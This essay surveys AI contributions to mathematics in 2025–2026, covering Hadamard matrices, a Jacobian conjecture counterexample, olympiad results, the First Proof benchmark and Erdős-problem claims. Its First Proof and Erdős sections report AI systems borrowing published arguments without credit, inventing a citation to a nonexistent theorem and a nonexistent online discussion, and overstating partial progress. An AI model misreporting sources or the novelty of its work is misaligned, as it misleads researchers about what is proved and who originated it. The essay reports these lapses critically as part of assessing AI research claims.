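On 12 August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and two collaborators announced matrices for order 668 and the eleven other open orders below 2,000. A computer can check the order-668 matrix by comparing every pair of its rows, 222,778 pairs in all. Egan and colleagues verified all twelve matrices by matrix multiplication, which is an equivalent check.

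The announcement consisted of one long string of signs and a short program to assemble it, with no account of how the team had found the matrices. Egan and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the matrices. Each contains an array that Goethals and Seidel had introduced decades earlier, which builds a large matrix from four smaller blocks. In the simplest version, each row of a block is the row above it shifted by one place, so the first row determines the rest. This reduces the search at order 668 from 446,224 signs to 664, in four rows of 166, with a border four places wide. That is still far too many signs to try every combination.

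At five of the other orders, the blocks of the matrices have an unusually even frequency spectrum, meaning that no repeating pattern stands out in their signs. Egan and colleagues estimated that at most one in 2⁵⁷ comparable solutions would be this even by chance, which suggests that the team searched only among sequences with this property. Egan and colleagues found no evidence of that restriction at order 668.

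Whether the matrices contain a new idea depends partly on whether their borders are new. Egan and colleagues credit the central array to Goethals and Seidel but cite no earlier source for the bordered versions that seven of the matrices use, which is weak evidence that the borders are new. The borders have certainly been useful, since Egan and colleagues, along with other researchers, used the same bordered designs to construct matrices at further orders, such as 2092 and 5788. Using these designs and other methods, they settled 38 more orders below 10,000. The smallest open order is now 2396.

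Little is public about how the people and the AI divided the work. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, quotes Alpöge describing it as "weekend fun" with two people "and of course claude", Anthropic's AI model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of unsolved problems, had included order 668 since February. Epoch AI provisionally marked it as solved by AI on the day of the announcement, and said it would revise this if it emerged that people had contributed significantly to the core ideas. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people had solved by actively directing an AI. It moved several problems to the new label, but did not say in its notice whether order 668 was among them.

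### The Jacobian counterexample

Alpöge had announced a more famous result on 19 July. It concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return several others, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volumes near each point. Where this determinant isn't zero, different inputs near the point give different outputs, so the map can be reversed there.

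A map can be reversible near every point without being reversible as a whole. On a spiral staircase seen from above, neighbouring steps lie in different places, but a step one full turn higher covers the one below it. The Jacobian conjecture, which the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939, is that a polynomial map is reversible as a whole, with a polynomial inverse, if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

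Alpöge's map takes three numbers x, y and z and returns these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Refuting the conjecture requires checking that the determinant is constant and that two different inputs give the same output. The second check can be done by hand. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives the output (−1/4, 0, 0). When x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2, both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also gives (−1/4, 0, 0).

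Near the point where x, y and z are all 0, the map is roughly (z, y, 2x), which has determinant −2. A computer algebra program can expand the full determinant in a moment, and every term except −2 cancels. By the next day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had checked the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

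The same map refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add more coordinates and leave them unchanged, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out. The two-dimensional case is still open, and Liu says it is the one experts mostly care about.

Alpöge has not explained how the map was found. In his announcement, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces, he thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the conjecture and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 "for working during the world cup final". So a person chose the question, but the prompts, the number of attempts and any mathematical hints are not public.

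Blind search is unlikely to have found the counterexample. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that making the determinant constant for a general map of this degree means satisfying over a thousand equations with far fewer adjustable coefficients. Something must have narrowed the search, whether an idea from the model, a hint from a person or a structure in the literature.

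### The idea behind the map

Tao also wrote up a geometric explanation that others had worked out after the announcement. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3 can come from three different pairs, because any of its roots could belong to the linear factor. But if the linear factor's root is known to be close to 1, and the cubic's roots change slightly to 1.01, 2 and 3, the linear factor's root must be 1.01. If a further condition fixes the scale of the factors and keeps their roots apart, multiplication is therefore reversible locally but three-to-one overall.

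The hard part is turning the collection of allowed pairs into ordinary three-dimensional space using only polynomials. Tao showed that this works under a particular restriction on the cubics, and recovered Alpöge's map almost exactly. He had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why the restriction works. Anatoli Vitushkin had earlier built a similar two-to-one map from quadratics, but it involved division, so it was not a counterexample.

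Once people understood the construction, they could extend it. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) uses another geometric description, based on the tangent lines of a plane curve, to build maps in which arbitrarily many inputs share a typical output. Gao credits Claude Fable 5 with help on the proofs. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows that elementary methods would have been enough to find a counterexample. This makes it more surprising that specialists had missed one since 1939, and it also makes it less clear that finding one required a new method.

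### What a checked object proves

A program can check every property that matters in a cap set, a Hadamard matrix or the Jacobian map by exact calculation, regardless of who or what proposed it. These objects therefore can't be false positives in the way that a persuasive but faulty proof can.

This protection depends on the check being exact. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a benchmark that accepts a proposed formula if it matches a known value to many digits. Its developers treat such formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. This caution is sensible because unequal numbers can agree to many digits. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is not a whole number, but it agrees with one to twelve decimal places, so a check to ten places would wrongly accept it as one.

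The check can also only confirm that an object exists, not that none does. If a system fails to find a cap set of 513 points in dimension 8, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak. Ruling one out takes a proof. Most open problems also need a proof, because they ask about every case rather than for a single example.

An exact check also doesn't show whether a result is new. Porto (2026) notes in *Beyond Correctness* that new families of counterexamples in higher dimensions were circulating within days of the Jacobian announcement. Each was easy to verify, but working out which results were already in someone else's work was slow and difficult. An answer to a well-studied open question is unlikely to have been retrieved from training data, since specialists would probably have known of an existing answer, but the method behind it may still be old.

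The mathematician Andrew Blumberg objected to the Jacobian result on the grounds that people "want to learn something from the answer". Mathematicians did learn something from the map, but they had to work out the explanation themselves, with some help from AI. Their explanation doesn't show how Fable arrived at the map, because the same formulas could have come from the idea about cubics, a different idea or a well-designed search.

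## Fresh problems that people had already solved: olympiad gold and First Proof

Another way to rule out a memorised answer is to write a new problem and keep its solution private until the system has finished. If the problem really is new, its solution can't be in the training data.

Even when a problem is new, a system can still use every textbook technique and the solutions to similar problems. For example, an examiner might replace the sum of the first n odd numbers with the sum of the first n even numbers. The question is new, but anyone who knows that the odd numbers form an n × n square of dots can add one more column of n dots and get n × (n + 1). Solving a new problem is therefore stronger evidence of discovery the further the problem is from the nearest solved one.

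### The 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every July, each worth seven points. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, Google's slower and more thorough reasoning system, each scored 35 of 42, enough for gold. Willison noted that both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6.

Unlike AlphaProof, which had helped win silver a year earlier, Gemini read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour limit, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reported that OpenAI's model had no external aids.

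According to GDN Online, the olympiad's own committee graded and certified Google's proofs, while OpenAI did not officially enter and had three outside medallists grade its proofs. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as saying that it prepared Gemini with good solutions to earlier problems and general hints. That material may well have included techniques for solving the new problems, though it could not have included the answers.

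### A new problem that needs only old techniques

Problem 1 shows how far known techniques can go. A triangle of dots has n dots along each side, where n is at least 3, and exactly n straight lines cover all the dots. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. How many of the n lines can be sunny?

The answer is 0, 1 or 3, however large the triangle is. One short proof starts by counting the 3n − 3 dots around the edge of a triangle with n dots to a side. A line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them. With ten dots to a side, the edge has 27 dots, and ten such lines could cover only 20. So at least one line must run along a side, and that line isn't sunny.

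Removing that line and the dots on it leaves a triangle with nine dots to a side, nine lines and the same number of sunny lines as before. The same count works for every triangle with more than three dots to a side, so one can repeat the step until each side has three dots.

That small triangle has six dots, three at the corners and three at the midpoints of the sides, and three lines have to cover them. There are two cases:

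- If one line runs along a side, two lines must cover the remaining three dots. One of them has to pass through two of those dots, which makes it parallel to a side, so at most one line is sunny.
- If no line runs along a side, each line covers exactly two dots. No line can join two corners, so each joins a corner to the midpoint of the opposite side, and all three are sunny.

Two sunny lines are therefore impossible. The other arrangements all exist, and adding sides back one at a time extends them to a triangle of any size.

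Counting to show that something must happen and removing a layer to reach a smaller case are both techniques that contestants learn in training. They can't have learned that counting the dots on the edge would solve this particular problem. The solver still has to notice that, but noticing it is a much smaller step than inventing a method.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argued that the five solved problems showed little new. They were rated between 5 and 25 on a difficulty scale where 30 means medium-hard, and Google had already announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30.

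### Why problem 6 was harder

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can cover all but one square in every row and every column of a 2,025 by 2,025 grid.

The obvious approach leaves the diagonal uncovered and puts one strip on each side of it in every row. The top and bottom rows need only one strip, so this takes 4,048 tiles. In a 4×4 grid, the same approach takes six tiles, but five are enough if the uncovered squares are the second in the top row, the fourth in the next, then the first and then the third. A two-by-two tile then fits in the middle, with four two-square tiles around it like the sails of a windmill. A larger version of this pattern covers the full-size grid with 2,112 tiles. A complete solution must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer.

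This is probably why both systems failed. The obvious arrangement looks optimal, and the familiar techniques give little reason to try the windmill. Neurohive's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Achieved Gold Medal Performance at IMO 2025* describes a separate attempt with a publicly available Gemini model, which stopped at 4,048. Of the 630 human contestants, 569 scored zero on the problem and only six solved it completely, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

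### Full marks in 2026

A year later, AI systems solved all six problems. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores at the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores. Companies received the problems after the contestants had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human intervention and that the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of a family of three.

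Deedy Das, an investor, also gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By his account, all four scored 42. His test was informal, so it is weaker evidence than the official grading.

These scores suggest that the failure on problem 6 was not a lasting limit. About as many people got full marks in 2026 as in 2025, when five did, so the 2026 exam was probably not much easier. Still, unlike a research problem, an olympiad problem has to be solvable in a few hours by a talented teenager with a fairly fixed set of techniques.

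### First Proof's trial run

First Proof applies the same idea to research instead of contests, using solved but unpublished questions that came up in mathematicians' own work. The project's founding paper, *First Proof* (2026), limits the test to the last and most clearly defined stage of research, when the question and its framework already exist.

In the first batch, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians posed ten questions and gave everyone a week to try them with AI. The organisers did not grade the answers or check how much people had helped the AI, so there is no official score. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts to present. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt looked over many of the proofs in circulation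 and found most bogus, though a few seemed possibly correct.

The solution that surfaced online that week was to a problem from Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2014. Hairer had forgotten about a partial proof on his own website, and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had kept a copy. A system that had seen it would still have had to complete the proof. But the author of a problem can be wrong about whether its solution is public, so calling a solution "unpublished" does not guarantee that a system has never seen any of it.

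### The second batch

The organisers ran the second batch themselves. Contributors could discuss their problems with AI beforehand only through services that kept no data, and each problem needed a proof of at most eight pages. During screening, the organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because an AI literature search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The screening models solved none of the remaining ten problems, although they had only 30 minutes for each.

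Four systems then had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check the results. Thirty expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. There were 39 submissions instead of 40 because a technical fault left one harness with no answer to problem 6.

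A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or had only errors too small for the referee to need to see the corrections. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this total combines the four systems' results, so it isn't any single system's score.

One of the passes was for a problem that had come out of four or five months' work by Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy. The task was to prove a result about lattices (regular grids of points) built from trees. Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs, and ChatGPT's cost $11. ChatGPT's proof followed the same general strategy as the human proof, which had never been public, so it is a good candidate for rediscovery.

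### A near-copy

Problem 2 was designed to test near-copying. A Möbius band is made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining the ends. If the strip is too short for its width, this can't be done without creasing the paper or letting it pass through itself. Richard Schwartz had proved that a smooth paper band must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide, settling a 1977 conjecture.

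For First Proof, Schwartz posed a version in which each triangle of the strip changes shape in a prescribed way, so that nobody could just cite the published theorem. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to be able to adapt it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

Three systems passed, and all three translated Schwartz's argument into the new setting, which took some work. One of them built a six-triangle example that surprised the referees. But *First Proof Second Batch* reports that solutions borrowed from Schwartz's paper almost line by line, down to his labels B, T, D and H. Two of the three systems didn't cite his paper, and the third cited it only as background for a different part of the proof. A reader who had never seen the paper could have mistaken the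 borrowed idea for a discovery.

The referees found similar faults in other answers. On problem 1, they suspected that two systems had drawn on work by the logician Dan Turetsky without citing it. On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem, and an invented citation like this can make an unproved claim look established. An argument borrowed without credit can also look original, so grading correctness alone would not have been enough to judge where the ideas came from.

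### Three arguments unlike the author's

On problems 3, 5 and 9, some of the AI arguments differed from the contributors' own.

Problem 3 is about coins whose weights add up to 1, each landing heads with probability p. The total weight of the coins that land heads is p on average. The question is for which values of p the chance that this total is at least p is itself at least p, however the weight is divided among the coins. This fails for p = 0.6, for example, because two coins of weight one half reach a total of 0.6 only if both land heads, which has a chance of 0.36.

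The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting the problem to a well-known conjecture about sums of numbers, which they considered the most important part of their proof. ProofCouncil, a harness from a team led by researchers at ETH Zurich, used a pairing argument and did not make this connection. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k for every whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees thought the p = 2/k result was new. Neither the contributors nor ProofCouncil settled every value of p.

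Problem 5 concerned an equation for a quantity under constant random disturbance, with an additional push that acts only where the quantity is exactly zero. The task was to decide whether the system can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. It can't, and the contributors had needed four or five weeks to prove this. ProofCouncil's proof used the same recent tool as theirs, the stochastic sewing lemma, but applied it differently and proved a stronger statement along the way. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless. It is probably best described as recombination, because after the lemma supplied the crucial estimate, the rest followed a classical route.

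Problem 9 asked what a certain family of numbers from algebra counts. Three systems each found a correct description, different from each other's and from the contributors'. The referees considered these descriptions somewhat less natural than the human one, which is a weakness because such a description is meant to make the numbers easier to understand.

### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems in October 2026, this time with proofs of up to twelve pages. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Because scores could be negative, a system could do better by leaving a problem blank than by submitting a bad answer. Siege, Anthropic's entry, withheld five of its ten answers.

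| Batch | System | Main model | Correct or passed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| Second | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| Second | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| Second | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| Third | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| Third | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, with another | 4 |
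| Third | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Third | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the third-batch scores. Scores in the two halves of the table are not directly comparable, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. Software faults also damaged Momus's run.

First Proof (2026) announced that each of the ten problems in the third batch was answered correctly by at least one system. The whole set cost $36 to run with GPT-6 Astra alone and $1,888 with ProofCouncil. Citations had improved but were still a weakness. Referees judged them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

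Humanize scored zero on First Proof, with major errors in every solution, even though its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was one of the four that Das credited with a perfect score at the 2026 olympiad. Humanize may not have got the best out of the model, but the result suggests that a perfect olympiad score is a poor predictor of performance on research questions, even ones with fairly short proofs.

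### What the contributors already knew

The First Proof results are good evidence that AI systems can produce research-level proofs that they have not memorised. Hairer's forgotten web page shows that an individual problem can leak, but it's hard to see how leaks could explain nine correct answers out of ten, or proofs that differ from the ones the contributors had kept private. Near-copies are a more serious concern, because in the second batch the systems tended to do best on problems that resembled results already in the literature.

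A First Proof question also comes with information that a researcher facing an open problem doesn't have: someone has already found an answer, the proof is short, and existing mathematics is enough to reach it. Sometimes the question includes the answer. Schwartz asked for a proof that √3 was the right number, so no system had to discover the number. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore prefer open problems, where success directly measures whether AI can extend a field.

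There were small exceptions. ProofCouncil's result for p = 2/k seems to be true and not proved before, even though the test was designed around problems people had already solved.

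## Forgotten answers: the disputed Erdős problem claims

First Proof's organisers knew that all their questions had answers, but nobody can be sure which questions on erdosproblems.com have already been answered. The mathematician Thomas Bloom uses the site to collect Paul Erdős's questions. Erdős left questions in many of his more than 1,500 papers, and other people's answers are scattered just as widely.

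### What "open" meant

Bloom began the list in 2023 for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He marks each problem as open or solved, and "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) says that, in practice, a problem is open if at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were open in this sense.

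Such searches often miss earlier solutions. Mehtaab Sawhney, one of Bubeck's co-authors, spent time on problem #490 as a graduate student before finding that someone had already solved it, in a paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't say which problem. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) mentions problem #707, to which Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

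### The October 2025 posts

On 12 October 2025, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 had "solved" Erdős problem #339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) describes what followed. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, reported ten such problems that were "listed as open", plus partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then omitted the phrase "listed as open" and wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

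Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI staff apologised and the original post disappeared. Bloom also said that the model's ability to search the literature was impressive enough without being described as something else.

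### What GPT-5 had actually done

Bloom's praise was deserved. Scientific American reported that Sawhney had been trying out ChatGPT for checking the literature when it pointed him to the reference for #339. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed that problem, along with many others, in a 100-page paper. About 700 later works cite the paper, and a person would have had to work out which of them were relevant. Sawhney and Sellke then went through every problem marked open on the site, giving GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and telling it to search for a solution despite the label.

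The account they published in November lists ten solved problems and ten with notable partial progress. Some of the answers were well hidden:

- The paper that settles #515 proves something more general in different vocabulary, and never mentions Erdős or the problem.
- Problem #1043 asks whether a certain region, defined by a polynomial, always casts a shadow of length 2 or less in some direction. Christian Pommerenke had shown in 1961 that it need not, but in a brief aside between two theorems, and most of the work was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs.
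- For #750, GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different question and supplied the missing step. The problem concerns networks, and asks for a large set of points with no links between them. The theorem gives two sets, with no links inside either, that together cover nearly all the points. The larger of the two must contain nearly half.

Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references in this search, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. They also settled problem #848 by combining one new idea from GPT-5 with suggestions already posted on the site. However, the ten solutions that Weil announced were all retrieved from existing work.

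### A proof without its source

Retrieval is easy to recognise when the model names the paper. Bubeck and colleagues also include a cautionary example from the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who got a proof from GPT-5 without it naming a paper.

Their question comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, but it can be stated in terms of people and lists. Each list contains some of the possible pairs among n people. For every group of two or more people, at least one list must contain an odd number of the pairs within that group. The question is how few lists are enough. Three people need only one list, containing all three pairs, because any two people form one pair and the whole trio forms three. Four people need more than one list. Every pair is itself a group, so a single list would have to contain all six pairs, but then it would contain an even number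 of pairs for the group of four.

GPT-5 at first kept giving an answer of roughly n, and once cited an online discussion that did not exist. When Guruswami and Gopalan challenged it, it produced an elegant proof that the number of lists must be at least n/2, rounded down. The two then showed that exactly that many lists are enough, and were delighted to have settled a question they had wondered about for years.

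Soon afterwards they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same answer, with the same proof, nearly three years earlier. When simply asked in a fresh session what it knew about the question, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper. GPT-5 most likely reproduced the proof from its training data, without giving the two experts any sign that it was not original.

### Seven hundred problems

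Google DeepMind soon ran a much larger test. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, it gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. Aletheia's checking step passed 212 answers as possibly correct, and mathematicians then reviewed those by hand. They could not give a clear verdict on 12. Of the other 200, they found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid proofs, but only under a reading of the problem that Erdős can't have intended. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question.

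Feng and colleagues sort those 13 into four groups:

- Apparently new solutions: #652 and #1051.
- Apparently new answers to one part of a problem: #654 and #1040.
- Solutions that Aletheia worked out but that people then found in the literature: #397, #659, #935 and #1089.
- Solutions that Aletheia itself located in the literature: #333, #591, #705, #992 and #1105.

That makes four new results and nine old ones. The study's first public version had five and eight, and *From Solvers to Research* still gives those figures. After the study appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a prolific contributor to Bloom's site, pointed out that #935 was almost identical to part of another Erdős problem, and that he had posted the same construction there on 20 November 2025. Feng and colleagues moved #935 from the new results to the rediscoveries on 5 February 2026.

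The number of new results had already fallen once, from as many as nine, while the team checked its findings before publication. According to Feng and colleagues, every reduction came from finding earlier work, and none from a mistake in a proof. They found searching for earlier work harder than checking the mathematics. Because more of it could still turn up, four is an upper limit, and they think it plausible that people had found even those results years ago without bothering to publish them.

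### How hard were the new ones?

Aletheia's counterexample to #654 is simple. Erdős asked whether, in any set of points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly as many different distances to the others as there are points. For a set of 400 points, Aletheia's construction puts 200 on the horizontal axis and 200 on the vertical, all in mirror-image pairs. From a point on the vertical axis, the two members of a horizontal pair are equally far away, so those 200 points give only 100 distances. The other 199 points on its own axis add at most 199 more, for a total of at most 299, and the same holds for a point on the horizontal axis. Aletheia used powers of 2 on one axis and powers of 3 on the other to keep any four points off a common circle. Erdős had written that the conjecture was perhaps too optimistic, and elsewhere he asked a version that also forbids three points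 on a line, which this example doesn't answer.

Problem #1051 is the most substantial of the four. It concerns increasing sequences of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that grow very fast, with the number of digits roughly doubling at each step. The question is whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + ... is always irrational, meaning that it can't equal a fraction p/q. Aletheia used a proof by contradiction. If the sum were p/q, the part left after the first few terms would equal p/q minus those terms, so multiplying it by q and by all the numbers used in those terms would give a positive whole number. But Aletheia showed that the sequence would also have to grow so regularly that this result eventually drops below 1, which is impossible for a positive whole number.

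Feng and colleagues found no earlier argument that seemed to have directly inspired this proof, though its main idea is a classical one. They call the problem "slightly non-trivial". They think none of the four results would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. They conclude that the solved problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. That was a fair description of what Aletheia could do in December 2025, but it soon stopped being true of AI in general. By the end of May 2026, models had solved problem #1196 and the far better-known unit distance problem.

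*From Solvers to Research* also warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include both proofs and solutions found in the existing literature, and nobody knows how many of the 700 were really unsolved.

### Three announcements by hobbyists

While Google DeepMind was still checking, two friends in their early twenties were trying publicly available models on the same list. Kevin Barreto was a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price had dropped out of university. They found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier.

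On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of #333, saying the problem was, to the best of their knowledge, the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours, another user pointed to a 1977 paper, co-written by Erdős, that had settled it. Aletheia had found that paper a few weeks earlier, but Google DeepMind had not yet published its results.

Problem #397 took longer to unravel. It concerns the numbers of ways to choose half of a collection, which are known as central binomial coefficients. There are 6 ways to choose two things from four, 20 ways to choose three from six, 70 for four from eight and 924 for six from twelve. Erdős and his co-author asked whether only finitely many products of different numbers of this kind are equal. Both Aletheia and, later, a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and the proof-writing system Aristotle found the same recipe for making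 infinitely many. Its smallest case is

20 × 70 × (ways to choose 50 from 100) = 6 × 924 × (ways to choose 49 from 98)

One can check this without computing the two enormous numbers, because the first is exactly 3.96 times the second. Dividing both sides by the second number leaves 20 × 70 × 3.96 on the left and 6 × 924 on the right, and both equal 5,544.

The 2012 Chinese selection test had asked essentially the same question, and solutions were on a public forum, where one poster had called the problem too easy.

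The third announcement has held up. By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had a solution to #728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. The problem uses factorials, where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For instance, with a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, the gap is 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. The theorem shows that the gap can be about as large as any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n, for infinitely many values of n, even when a and b are neither tiny nor close to n.

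*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. After some rearranging, the problem is to find a number m whose central binomial coefficient is divisible by enough copies of every small prime. The number of copies of a prime equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in that prime's base, by Ernst Kummer's classical theorem. For m = 3 the coefficient is 20, or 2 × 2 × 5. Adding 3 to itself takes two carries in binary (11 + 11) and one in base 5.

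The proof therefore needs an m that produces many carries for every small prime at once. The numbers just after m must also not be divisible by unusually high powers of those primes. A counting argument shows that such an m exists. When M is large, the numbers from M to 2M that fail either condition for some small prime are too few to fill the range.

Contributors to Bloom's site searched hard for an earlier solution, and Tao found further related papers, but nobody found an earlier proof of the theorem, only closely related results. Carl Pomerance had used the same fact about carries as the new proof, and the same idea that digits behave as if they were random, to prove that for any fixed k, the number n + k divides the central binomial coefficient for almost all n. The new proof has to handle a run of such numbers at once, and the run gets longer as n grows. After seeing it, Pomerance extended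 his method to reach similar results.

#397 had a published answer, but #728 had only a published method, as was typical of that winter's successes. Feng and colleagues counted eight Erdős problems that language models had fully solved with no earlier solution then known, plus two partial cases. Barreto, a co-author who was partly responsible for four of the eight, stresses that the arguments in those four closely follow earlier human ones.

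### The community's tally

Tao started a public wiki to keep track of all this. It is no longer updated, and its last entries date from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* counted the problems in each category:

| Wiki category | What it records | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Little human involvement, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI alongside literature | Little human involvement, comparable work found afterwards | 24 |
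| AI building on literature | Little human involvement, comparable work known beforehand | 37 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human involvement | 116 |
| Literature search | AI-assisted search for earlier work | 77 |
| Formalisation | A proof or result put into a formal language | 184 |
| Rewriting | Help with presentation | 9 |
| Computation | Help with calculation | 3 |

These numbers can't be added to get a total, because one problem can appear in several categories. The entries also include partial, incorrect and unchecked results, and the wiki doesn't record how many problems people tried without success.

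The most useful comparison is between the 57 and the 24. Both lists cover results that looked new when a system produced them, but someone later found comparable earlier work for the 24. If the two lists hardly overlap, that is about three in ten of the results. More of the 57 may well join the 24 as people keep looking, and a result would move back only if the earlier work turned out not to be comparable.

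### Testing for retrieval

Without access to a model's training data, outsiders have only indirect evidence about where an answer came from. The most obvious test is to search the literature. After October 2025, Bloom, Tao and others began posting their unsuccessful searches on the site, including ones by GPT-5. Bubeck and colleagues call such a record a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists.

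Any judgment that an answer is new has to be tentative, because a literature search can confirm that an earlier answer exists but can't rule one out. The earlier answer may be in another language, in another field's vocabulary, or in a remark by people who had never heard of the question, as happened with #1089. It may also have circulated among specialists who thought it too minor to publish. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open research problems, dropped a question from an earlier version after a second review found the answer in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even when experts have both texts, they may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one.

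A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain nothing. If a solution first appeared after the cutoff and the system didn't look it up, the system can't have got its answer from that solution. Epoch AI (2026) reports such dates for its benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, where every solution is more recent than the latest published cutoff of any model tested. But these dates only rule out sources that somebody knows about. A model with a 2025 cutoff could still have learned an answer from a forgotten paper from 1961.

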